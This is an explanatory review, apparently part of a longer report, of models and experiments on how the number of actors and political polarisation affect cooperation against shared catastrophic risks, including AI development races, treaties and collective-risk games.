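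This result depends on the actors' errors being independent. If all twenty relied on the same flawed study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistake would stay at 16 per cent. Having more actors helps when the project is a good one. With a true value of +1, a lone actor would wrongly pass it up 16 per cent of the time, while four actors would almost never all do so. But if good and bad projects are equally common, going from one actor to four adds about twice as many harmful acts as it saves missed opportunities. Having four actors is therefore worse unless a missed opportunity is more than about twice as bad as a harmful act, and with an engineered virus the harmful act is plausibly far worse. Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that turned out badly, in which Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for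 "a spot of hunting", something many others could have done but had not.

The opposite problem to the curse affects agreements that need everyone's consent. Suppose that a treaty would benefit everyone, with a true value of +1, and each party judges it with the same random error. Each approves with probability 0.841, so four parties all approve only half the time, and twenty only 3 per cent of the time. Parliaments that must ratify the treaty add further chances to block it. By the same formula, then, spreading the power to act leads to too many harmful projects, and spreading the power to block leads to too few good treaties. Governments can reduce the second problem by letting a treaty take effect once a set number of countries have ratified it, but this does not help if the treaty is worthless without a particular country that has not ratified.

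An actor who knows about the curse can reason that its decision matters only if everyone else has held back, which is itself evidence against going ahead. It should then require a higher estimate of the project's value before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much higher for projects whose true values average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, at least one of four actors would carry out the harmful project in the example about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50. The group would miss few projects that are as beneficial as this one is harmful, since at least one actor would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time.

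This remedy doesn't always work so well. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of juries applies to actors who receive only a yes-or-no signal. If each signal is right three times in four, and good and bad projects are equally common and matter equally, rational actors who can't confer may still carry out a little over 40 per cent of the bad projects, however many actors there are. If fifteen such actors decided by majority vote instead, they would approve fewer than 2 per cent of them. Talking and voting work much better than private caution, but they require actors to share what they know and accept being outvoted. Hostility can prevent this, even though it doesn't cause the curse.

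Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, by whatever method suits the case. They admit that the principle would have had embarrassing results in the past. Galileo might have deferred to the Church, and Daniel Ellsberg might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, since most officials with access to them presumably opposed publication. On Galileo, they reply that scholars of earlier centuries may have been too deferential to begin with, so the unilateralist's curse moved them closer to the right amount of independence. On Ellsberg, they suggest that people who are unable to act could also get a say.

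A different objection is that societies already have defences. Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such mistakes. Armstrong also doubts that one city would start cooling the planet over the objections of the rest of the world. He thinks the curse is most dangerous where past experience has produced few safeguards: rare but extreme risks, badly regulated fields and new technologies. His main example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Armstrong accepts the mathematics, but on his account the number of actors matters much less where institutions can stop a bad decision before it causes harm.

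### Races to build advanced AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combines the number of actors and the hostility between them in one formula. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If m is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

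Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, and that all teams have chosen the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/m. To win in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/m. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at s = m/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore

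1 − m/(e × n) when m is below e × n, and zero otherwise.

The table gives the risk for m = 1.

| Teams | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 per cent |
| 5 | 0 | 60 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 10 | 0 | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |

Only the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) matters, so doubling the number of teams does as much harm as doubling their enmity. Two bitter rivals are in far more danger than ten mild ones. The formula therefore supports both parts of the claim about power diffusion and polarisation, but it shows that neither is enough by itself, since a world with many teams can avoid disaster if enmity is low.

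The risk also depends on what the teams know. With two bitter rivals and m = 1, it rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own skill, and stays at 67 per cent if they also know each other's. This need not contradict Keohane's view that information is one of the main things institutions provide, because his governments use it to check whether others are keeping a bargain. The teams in the race have no bargain, so they learn only how hard they have to push.

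More teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the strongest team always wins. A disaster can therefore happen only if even the best team is weak, which is less likely when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and m = 6, the risk is about 2.1 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five. At m = 1, with the same enmity and private knowledge, extra teams raise the risk as usual, from 56 per cent for two to 72 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues regard the exception as narrow and generally favour mergers between teams, although their model leaves out the dangers of a single dominant project.

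They also assume that, at full enmity, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster and values both at 0. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause until it is safe. They define superintelligence as an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which would do harm C to both countries. The value of a safe victory is set at 1, and C is measured on the same scale. W is the winner's advantage, which partly reflects hostility, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.

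When two states are equal, W = 1 and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If C is below about 1.6, this advantage leads both to race, although both would do better if both paused. From about 1.6 to 8.9, either a mutual pause or a mutual race is stable, and the outcome depends on trust, as it did with the known threshold. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A mutual pause would therefore be stable if governments considered a loss of control twice as bad as a safe victory is good, but they might still race.

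A mutual pause can be more stable when the two AI powers are closer to equal. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, the laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless C is above about 3.6. On these formulas, power diffusion may therefore help when it lets a second country catch up.

Other assumptions in the model also favour a pause. If both states pause, one of them later builds superintelligence with no risk, and neither has to worry that the other is secretly cheating. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, open letters and the founding of government AI safety institutes as evidence that leaders increasingly fear a loss of control. But much of that evidence shows concern among researchers and the public, and no poll shows how a government would weigh the danger against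 a lead over its rival. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Roussel and colleagues leave out third countries but expect that more players would make a pause harder to keep. Extending their formula to several equal states supports this. The value of C at which a mutual pause becomes stable rises from 1.6 for two states to about 2.5 for three and 3.7 for ten, and never exceeds 4.2 for any number of states. Hostility matters at least as much over this range. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two states need a C of only 0.8 and three need 1.4, so three moderately hostile states could keep a pause more easily than two states that would lose everything if defeated.

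## Models of how divided aims narrow the room for agreement

The models above treat each country as a single actor with settled aims. Real governments negotiate with each other while answering to parliaments, parties and interest groups at home. A treaty can therefore fail because people inside one country disagree, or because no version of it suits every country.

### The two-level game

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this double bargain a "two-level game". At Level I, negotiators work out a tentative agreement. At Level II, each takes it home, where others accept or reject it unchanged, because any amendment would reopen the international talks. Putnam counts any approval that a deal needs to work as "ratification". Trade unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme have in effect refused to ratify it, and in 1930 the Japanese military had a special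 role in approving a naval treaty.

A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that would pass at home. A deal is possible only if the win-sets overlap, so smaller win-sets make failure more likely. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina negotiated several tentative agreements, but one country or the other rejected them for domestic reasons. Putnam thought war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

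Suppose a treaty's strictness is measured on a scale that starts at 0, meaning no treaty. Each legislator has an ideal strictness, and dislikes a treaty that is too strict as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. A legislator whose ideal is 30 will accept anything up to 60, which is as far from 30 as 0 is. Foreign partners insist on at least 50. Ratification requires two thirds of the votes, as in the US Senate, where the nuclear test-ban treaty fell short in 1999.

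In a clustered chamber, members' ideals are spread evenly from 20 to 50 and average 35. Two thirds of them want at least 30, so the chamber will ratify anything up to 60. The partners' minimum is 50, so a deal is possible between 50 and 60. In a divided chamber, half the members want 10 and half want 60. The average is still 35, but a two-thirds majority now needs votes from the camp at 10, which accepts nothing above 20. No deal is possible, although half the chamber would accept a treaty more than twice as strict as the partners' minimum.

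The damage depends on the voting rule. If a simple majority were enough and the ambitious camp held 51 per cent of the seats, the divided chamber could ratify anything up to 120, while the clustered one could go no higher than 70. But a small swing at the next election would reverse the divided chamber's position.

Affective polarisation can block a treaty even when the camps are close on policy. If 40 per cent of the clustered chamber belong to the opposition and vote against any treaty the president negotiates, the treaty can't get two thirds of the votes, even if every opposition member privately prefers it to no treaty. Division between countries can raise the minimum that the partners will accept. If that minimum rises from 50 to 65, even the clustered chamber won't approve enough to satisfy them.

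### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis extended this reasoning to all kinds of political system in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). A veto player is an actor whose consent is needed to change policy, such as a president, a second chamber or a party in a coalition. Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, as their aims diverge, and as each becomes more united internally.

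An extra veto player does not narrow the room for agreement if its aims lie within the range of those already there. On the scale used above, ten veto players with an ideal of 30 leave as much room as one. Veto players with ideals of 30 and 60 can agree on anything up to 60. Adding one at 45 does not change that limit, but adding one at 20 cuts it to 40.

Treaties that require unanimity make every country a veto player. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, supposes that a joint project is worth v to the average country, and that each country's own value is equally likely to fall anywhere within h/2 of that average. If h is greater than 2v, some countries may lose from the project, and the chance that all n countries gain is

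P = [(v + h/2) / h]ⁿ.

The table applies the formula with v = 1.

| Spread of aims (h) | 2 countries | 5 countries | 10 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 2.5 | 81 per cent | 59 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 4 | 56 per cent | 24 per cent | 6 per cent |

The number of countries matters only when their aims are far enough apart, because each additional country is then another possible objector. The countries that object here really would lose from the treaty, whereas those in the earlier calculation about unanimous consent objected because they were mistaken about it.

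Countries that gain from a joint project can compensate those that lose, with money or concessions on another issue, so the project can go ahead whenever its total value is positive. Harstad warns, however, that voters who expect compensation have a reason to appoint a negotiator less keen on the project than they are. If enough countries do this, allowing these side payments can make agreement less likely than forbidding them.

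Most environmental treaties avoid the problem by having few parties. According to *Increased political polarization found to thwart global environmental goals* (ASU News, 2021), countries have made more than 3,600 such agreements since the nineteenth century. About 80 per cent have only two parties, and fewer than 1 per cent have 100 or more. A small agreement is enough for many local problems, but eradicating a disease requires more countries to take part.

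Division can also make a party reject a policy it currently thinks worthwhile. Suppose two parties must both agree to introduce a policy or to repeal it. The benefit this year is 0.75, and next year's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The reluctant party puts the cost at 0.7 and the keener party puts it at 0.5, so both would gain this year. But if the benefit drops to 0.6 next year, the reluctant party will want repeal and the keener one will refuse.

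In Harstad's model, if next year counts as much as this one, the expected loss from being stuck in this way is half the square of the gap between the two costs. Here the loss is 0.02, so the reluctant party accepts any policy with a benefit above 0.72, and the policy passes. If the keener party now lowers its estimate of the cost to 0.1, the loss rises to 0.18 and the reluctant party requires a benefit of 0.88. It therefore rejects the policy, although its own view of the costs has not changed.

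### Agreements that must outlast governments

A treaty can also lose members when elections bring in governments that withdraw from it. Suppose five countries sign a treaty, and each election in each country has a 10 per cent chance of producing such a government. After three elections in every country, the probability that all five are still members is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 per cent. With two countries, the probability that both remain would be 53 per cent. If the main parties within each of the five countries agreed more closely, so that the chance of withdrawal at each election was 2 per cent, the probability that all five remain would be 74 per cent.

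This calculation assumes that elections in different countries are independent. If the same political mood spreads across borders, all five countries are more likely to stay in, but several are also more likely to leave at once. The calculation also treats any withdrawal as final, although the United States has rejoined the Paris agreement once and many treaties can survive the loss of a member.

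Governments may commit to less merely because they expect a partner to break its promises or withdraw, even if it never does. Putnam distinguishes choosing to break a promise from "involuntary defection", in which a government can't keep its promise because it lacks support at home. In the mid-1980s German officials feared that the Reagan administration would be politically unable to deliver any budget deficit cut it promised, however sincere the president was. The economist Martin Richardson and a co-author found that when the depth of cooperation affects the chance that a country will leave, the possibility of exit makes it best to begin with less cooperation.

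American presidents can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties need by making agreements that don't go to the Senate. But a later president can leave these more easily, and in the long run they make the United States look less reliable, according to an interview in *Five questions on polarization and international politics*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute. *Polarization and US foreign policy*, a review of research, cites Kenneth Schultz's argument that polarisation also makes the United States less able to learn from past policy mistakes.

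Elections also affect talks that are still under way. Spycher (2024) suggests in *Elections and Political Polarisation* that the mismatch between short election cycles and long treaty commitments may help explain the limited success of climate cooperation. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018) found in *Reelection and Renegotiation* that the threat of losing office can make negotiations more or less likely to succeed, depending on how the interests of governments and voters conflict.

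Polarisation can even give a government a reason to sign. In Harstad's model, a party values public money more while it holds office, because it can direct the money to its favourite projects. It would therefore like its successors to pay for long-term goods such as a stable climate, but when they take office they reason in the same way. The problem is worse when the parties' preferences differ more. A treaty that binds future governments offers a way out, so more countries may join. The largest stable membership is

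m = 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/ε²), rounded down.

Here β is the weight a government gives to the future beyond ordinary discounting, with 1 meaning no bias towards its own term, and ε is the benefit of a country's effort to each other country, as a fraction of the benefit to itself. If ε is a quarter, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises membership from three countries to five. But for a pure global public good ε is 1, and membership stays at three whatever β is. (Barrett's rule gave larger numbers because his countries face a fixed cost per unit of effort, while in this model the cost rises.) Polarisation may therefore encourage treaties against pollution that mostly harms the country producing it, but it does not enlarge the coalition against a danger that threatens everyone equally.

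Governments may also prefer a treaty that is easy to break, because it can improve their chances of re-election. If the penalties are strong enough to make every political party comply, voters who care about the treaty have no reason to prefer one party to another. With weaker penalties, only the greener party will comply, and voters who want compliance have a reason to choose it. Harstad shows that a party less concerned about the environment can benefit in the same way if most voters would rather not comply.

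### Two models of polarisation within a country

Perrings, Hechter and Mamada (2021), in *National polarization and international agreements*, modelled how a country's commitment to an environmental treaty changes as its obligations grow. In their model, political parties share responsibility for the national decision to varying degrees, and each loses an amount of electoral support that depends on its position. Voters and interest groups can draw parties back towards one another by punishing those that stray too far from the voters' and groups' own positions. This pressure is weaker when the voters and groups are polarised.

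They found that polarisation typically changes how strongly a country responds, but not whether its commitment rises or falls. That depends more on how the obligations change. Treaties often begin with easy obligations to attract members and tighten them later, which could reduce commitment even in a country with little polarisation. Perrings's statement to ASU News that "polarization leads to greater treaty non-compliance" is stronger than the published result.

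Perrings also noted that American voters can influence party positions on an agreement most directly through congressional elections, but only if Congress has a say in it. A president who bypasses the Senate to avoid a hostile minority therefore also removes one pressure that might moderate the parties. The model covers environmental obligations that grow over time, so it may be a poor guide to agreements that require one large step at the start, such as closing a class of laboratories.

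Vasconcelos, Constantino, Dannenberg and colleagues (2021) asked in *Segregation and clustering of preferences erode socially beneficial coordination* whether polarisation can do harm even when everyone prefers the same outcome. In their model, people differ only in how much they value that outcome. Those who act gain if enough others do too, and lose otherwise. A summary from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study gives the example of moving to a safer messaging service, which is useless until one's contacts move too.

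Differences in preferences turned out to be harmless by themselves and sometimes helpful. To see why in a simpler case, suppose that ten people will each switch to the new service once a certain share of the people they can see have switched. If all ten need 45 per cent, nobody switches. If their thresholds are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent, the average is still 45, but the person who needs 0 per cent switches first, which persuades the next, and so on until all ten have switched.

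If the same ten people are split into two groups that can't see each other, with the five keenest in one group, those five all switch, while the other five see nobody switching and stay put. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise found that segregated networks hinder coordination, mainly when people's contacts give them a misleading picture of what the wider population wants. An online experiment with 750 people supported this conclusion.

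The result applies most directly to citizens, who may wrongly think that the other camp would never support a precaution. It fits governments less well, because they have diplomats and intelligence services to find out what others want. It also assumes that people agree on the best course of action, so it leaves out the direct conflicts of interest in Putnam's and Tsebelis's work.

### Shared purpose between powers

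The political scientist John Ruggie made a similar point about great powers in *International Regimes, Transactions, and Change* (1982). He argued that an order rests on power and on "social purpose", a shared idea of what power is for. This challenged hegemonic stability theory, which implied that the post-war economic order should weaken as America's lead shrank. Western governments after 1945 wanted open trade, but also the freedom to protect jobs and welfare at home, a combination Ruggie called "embedded liberalism". In the 1970s power was moving from the United States to allies that largely shared this purpose, such as West Germany and Japan, so the order could survive.

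A recent extension of Ruggie's argument leads to a gloomier conclusion about the present. Over the past twenty years power has moved towards China, India and other countries whose political systems, levels of development and ideas about world order differ much more from those of the United States and its allies. The World Trade Organization brought China, India and Brazil into its inner circle, and then stalled because the enlarged circle could not agree. The climate regime kept its wide membership by replacing binding targets with voluntary ones. Institutions can adapt to divided aims by dropping contested subjects, relying on informal promises or splitting into rival clubs. These changes preserve some cooperation but take institutions further from common global rules.

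This account explains why similar shifts in power can have different results. But it does not fully separate the effect of numbers from the effect of aims, because the trade organisation's inner circle became both larger and more diverse. It also fits poorly with the American withdrawals from the Paris agreement and the World Health Organization, where the leading power's own aims changed. Domestic polarisation more directly explains why American policy on Paris kept reversing.

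Hostility, as distinct from different aims, can prevent a deal that both sides would otherwise want. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to one power and 6 to its rival, and each counts some fraction of the other's gain as its own loss. The rival will refuse once that fraction exceeds 0.6. If both gain 10, neither refuses unless the fraction exceeds 1. Rivals can therefore dislike each other a great deal and still agree to prevent a catastrophe that would ruin both. Agreement is harder if the terms would expose one side's military secrets or preserve the other's technological lead, because the gains are then unequal.

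### When division helps, or does less harm

A divided legislature can be an advantage in negotiations. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who plainly can't make concessions may force the other side to make them. During the talks over the Panama Canal treaty, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the result. Humphreys found in *Strategic Ratification* that ratification requirements consistently help negotiators when the ratifiers act strategically, even in settings where earlier models had found no effect.

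This advantage usually means that a partner must do more. Suppose that two similar countries must together supply 100 units of effort and would normally supply 50 each. If one country's legislature will accept no more than 40, Harstad's model predicts that the other country will supply 60, provided its own legislature allows it. If that legislature will accept no more than 55, the countries reach no agreement and the danger may go unaddressed.

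Veto players can also make a promise more believable, because the same obstacles that delay a policy make it harder to reverse. In Harstad's model, a government that wants to break a treaty must persuade every veto player, including the one most committed to keeping it. This helps only if withdrawal requires their consent, so it does not help where a president can withdraw without it.

Disagreement inside governments sometimes makes international agreement easier. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam found that in each government a powerful minority already wanted what foreigners were demanding but could not win alone. He thought a united Japanese government would probably not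 have met the demands. Each minority gained from having allies abroad, but such alliances would be harder to arrange if the parties were divided over cooperation with foreigners itself.

A common threat may bring hostile camps closer together, and this can help even if they don't fully agree. In the divided chamber described earlier, if fear of the danger raised the reluctant camp's ideal from 10 to 25, it would accept a treaty at 50, the partners' minimum. But a common threat may not have this effect. Perrings observed that many governments responded to COVID-19 by passing responsibility down to states, cities and municipalities, instead of mounting the coordinated effort under the World Health Organization that one might have expected. And if the threat that unites a country is a rival power, both camps may become less willing to sign anything with that rival.

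Even without a new threat, parties that disagree on most subjects may agree about one risk. Win-sets are specific to each issue, so two parties with ideals of 10 and 60 on climate policy could both want 40 on laboratory safety. *Polarization and US foreign policy* also describes research in which domestic institutions and international realities limit how far nationalist leaders can change course. To act on their agreement about one risk, governments may have to keep it separate from their other disputes. That makes it harder to compensate a reluctant country with concessions on other issues, so the approach works best when every country whose consent matters already gains from the agreement itself.

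## Laboratory experiments on groups facing a shared loss

The models in the last two sections rest on assumptions about how people choose. Experimenters can test some of these assumptions by giving people real money and a common problem, then changing only one feature. For example, they can add players without adding hostility, or pair people with opponents while keeping the number of players the same.

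### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that many later experimenters have adapted. Six anonymous players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then sees what the others paid. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, all players keep the money they have left. If it holds less, they risk losing all their remaining money, and they don't get back what they paid in. The chance of loss was 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

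A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group goes home with €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps €40 only if the group escapes the loss, so the average payoff is €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Groups that fail at a 10 per cent risk may therefore simply have judged well. At 90 per cent, everyone does five times better if the group succeeds, but each player would like the others to pay more than their share, and nobody wants to pay into an account that will fall short. Barrett's treaty with a known threshold involves the same problem of trust.

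Even at a 90 per cent risk, only about half the groups reached the target. Groups in some later experiments did much better, although they had the same number of players, a target that again required half their combined money, and a penalty that was just as severe on average. In Bonn, 15 of 17 ordinary groups succeeded, with each player starting with the equivalent of only €10. In Barcelona, where players started with €40 as in the original, all 24 did. The Barcelona players were members of the public at a fair, and the researchers promised to spend the common fund on planting trees, whereas the original fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. Whatever the reason, the share of groups that succeeded in very similar games has ranged from about half to all, so a difference between two experiments is weak evidence about the effect of any single feature, and comparisons within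 one experiment are safer.

### More players

Wang, Jusup and colleagues recruited 351 students in Kunming, China, for *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) and put them in groups of three, seven or eleven. The target rose in proportion to group size, so a fair share was always 20 units, and groups that fell short faced a 50 per cent risk of loss. A little over half the groups of three reached the target, compared with just over 30 per cent of the groups of seven and about 10 per cent of the groups of eleven.

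Other groups played the same game but could communicate in a limited way, by answering up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target and whether they wanted the others to do more. The success rate rose to over 90 per cent in groups of three, 60 per cent in groups of seven and about 20 per cent in groups of eleven. Many groups that fell behind without communication gave up, but when players could communicate, the more generous ones kept paying. Larger groups still did worse, and groups of seven that could communicate did only about as well as groups of three that could not. The rise from 10 to 20 per cent in groups of eleven is weak evidence, because there were only eight such groups in each condition and it probably means two successes instead of one.

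People in the larger groups were not clearly more selfish, because the average payment per player did not differ significantly with group size. Arithmetic may partly explain why larger groups did worse. If players choose independently and pay 18 units on average, with a standard deviation of 5, when the target requires an average of 20, a group of three will still reach the target about 24 per cent of the time, because one generous member can make up the difference. In a group of eleven, high and low payments tend to cancel out, and the chance falls to 9 per cent. If the average payment were 22, the larger group would do better, with a 91 per cent chance against 76 per cent for the group of three. Real players see one another's payments and adjust, which this calculation ignores, but it suggests that extra players can do most harm when willingness to contribute is already slightly too low.

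Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in northern China and then with volunteers from 33 countries on six continents. Success rates were nearly the same each time, so mixing nationalities was not an obstacle in itself. But these volunteers had no quarrel with one another, so the result is a poor guide to how groups of rivals would behave.

A second comparison of group sizes points in the same direction as the one from Kunming but adds only a little evidence. In Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, 15 groups of six and 15 groups of 18 played at a 90 per cent risk. Nine of the smaller groups and five of the larger ones succeeded in their first game. If size made no difference, a gap this wide would appear about a quarter of the time.

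### Unequal wealth

In the experiments described so far, all players started with equal sums, but countries differ in wealth. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues, 2018) reports the Barcelona experiment, which involved 324 people. In about half the groups, the six players started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. All the groups, equal and unequal, reached the target, but in the unequal ones the poorest players gave about 71 per cent of their money and the richest about 47 per cent. Because no group failed, the experiment could not show whether inequality makes failure more likely when cooperation is harder.

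Earlier experiments that Vicens and colleagues review suggest that inequality can make cooperation harder. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues found in 2011 that groups of rich and poor players reached the target less often than equal groups, but that their chances recovered when players could announce how much they planned to give. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), the announcements let rich players signal that they would compensate for the poor players' smaller means, and the poor players trusted them. In another experiment, cooperation fell when the rich players also faced a lower risk of loss. A wealthy country that expects to survive a pandemic better than its neighbours may have a similar reason to do less.

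Disagreement about fairness can also leave a group short of its target. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2023), 240 people played an online game in groups of four, two with £20 and two with £10. Each group had to raise £30, half its combined wealth. Before the game, players said what they thought rich and poor members should each pay. If everyone had followed these judgements, the groups would have failed, even though they had only four members and the players were not enemies. Poorer players again gave a larger proportion of their wealth. It made little difference whether an arithmetic task or a lottery determined players' starting sums.

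None of these games includes a player who could save the group alone. Even the richest player in the Barcelona experiment could pay at most €40 of the €120 needed. The experiments therefore can't test hegemonic stability theory, which concerns a leader with both the means and a reason to act without waiting for the others.

### Uncertain thresholds and outside shocks

Groups can also fail because they don't know how much effort will be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in the experiment behind their "dividing line". As Hurlstone and colleagues describe the experiment, each of the five conditions had ten groups of ten players. A player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution,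 then bought their chips in a single round.

The middle column of the table shows what moving the group one chip closer to safety is worth to the buyer. This value follows from the rules of the game, assuming the group's total is already within the uncertain range.

| Chips required to avoid the loss | Reduction in the buyer's own expected loss from one more chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
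| Exactly 150 | €15 for the last chip required, otherwise nothing | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.36 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.71 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.48 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

An expensive chip paid for itself only in the first two rows, which are also the only rows where any group succeeded. The theory therefore predicted well where cooperation would collapse, but it predicted success less well, because most groups failed in the 145-to-155 condition even though players had a selfish reason to keep buying. In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make cooperation collapse.

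If scientists could narrow the range in time, cooperation might recover. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people at an Australian university, who played in groups of six over ten rounds. In most groups, players knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range encouraged players to contribute and made disaster less likely, and it didn't do so reliably. A late warning must be precise, and even then a group may have lost too much time or trust to recover.

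When players are uncertain about the threshold, they also tend to pledge less than they say the group should aim for, and then pay less than they pledged. When they know the threshold, their proposals, pledges and payments are close together. Climate diplomacy has a similar gap between what countries say and what they do. Such a gap doesn't require hostile governments or a large number of countries, since it can appear in a group of six or ten people with no history of conflict.

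*Cooperative climate action under background risk* (Luo, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outside shocks weaken cooperation by making people more cautious about their own savings. The 312 participants in Bonn were mostly students. Some groups faced an additional 20 per cent chance of losing everything, whether or not they reached the target. Fifteen of 17 groups reached the target without this risk, and 15 of 17 did so with it. In a third condition, larger payoffs made up for the extra risk, and 17 of 18 groups succeeded. Players who faced the additional risk gave more in the first round than those who did not.

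With so few groups, the experiment could have detected only a large drop. The shock was also a random draw by a computer, which, unlike a war or a trade dispute, gave players no reason to resent one another. Luo and colleagues also found that a player's political orientation had no significant effect on giving. This is a useful result about left and right, but the players were anonymous, so they could not favour their own side or punish the other.

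### Political opponents

Researchers can study hostility directly by telling players which party their partner supports. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that did this with 1,842 Democratic and Republican voters in August and September 2024, shortly before the presidential election. One participant in ten received real money for one of their decisions.

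The first study, with 346 people, used a trust game. Player A has $2.50 and can keep it or send it to player B. If A sends it, B chooses between $3.75 for each of them and $11 for B alone. Each participant made decisions in both roles, with a partner from their own party, one from the other party and one whose party they did not know.

Someone may take the $11 out of greed, regardless of politics. The second study, with 494 people, removed this motive. In its "nastiness game", B receives a fixed $2.50 once A has sent the money, then decides only whether A gets $3.75 or nothing.

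| Game and partner | Participants who trusted the partner | Average share of such partners they expected to repay trust | Share who did repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, own party | 63.3 per cent | 49.0 per cent | 66.5 per cent |
| Trust game, other party | 44.5 per cent | 24.6 per cent | 46.5 per cent |
| Nastiness game, own party | 74.1 per cent | 68.4 per cent | 91.9 per cent |
| Nastiness game, other party | 47.2 per cent | 36.2 per cent | 66.0 per cent |

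There are always two players, so partisanship alone explains why people treated supporters of their own party and the other party differently. The effect is large. In the nastiness game, 8 per cent of participants left a supporter of their own party with nothing, but 34 per cent did this to an opponent. Compared with how they treated a partner of unknown party, people consistently treated opponents worse, but only sometimes treated their own side better. Many of those who left an opponent with nothing in the nastiness game also felt justified. When asked what they ought to do, they most often answered that they should send nothing, the most extreme answer available.

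Fetchenhauer and colleagues conclude that participants were right to be sceptical of opponents, but participants were too sceptical. They expected about a quarter of opponents to repay trust in the first game, and nearly half did. They also underestimated their own side, by a slightly smaller margin, so much of the error was general pessimism. More accurate beliefs would not have removed the reason to distrust opponents, however. Participants who sent $2.50 to an opponent in the trust game got back $1.74 on average, so they would have made more by keeping the money. In the nastiness game the average return was $2.48, which is almost break-even.

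The third study, with 1,002 people, tested a remedy. Half the participants watched a short film in which pairs of strangers build a piece of furniture together, learn that they disagree about politics and agree to discuss it over a beer. The film made people like their opponents slightly more. The share who trusted an opponent rose from 54.9 to 58.6 per cent, which could be due to chance. The share who left an opponent with nothing fell from 28.5 to 21.9 per cent, which is less likely to be due to chance. However, the film did not significantly reduce the tendency to be nasty only to the other party.

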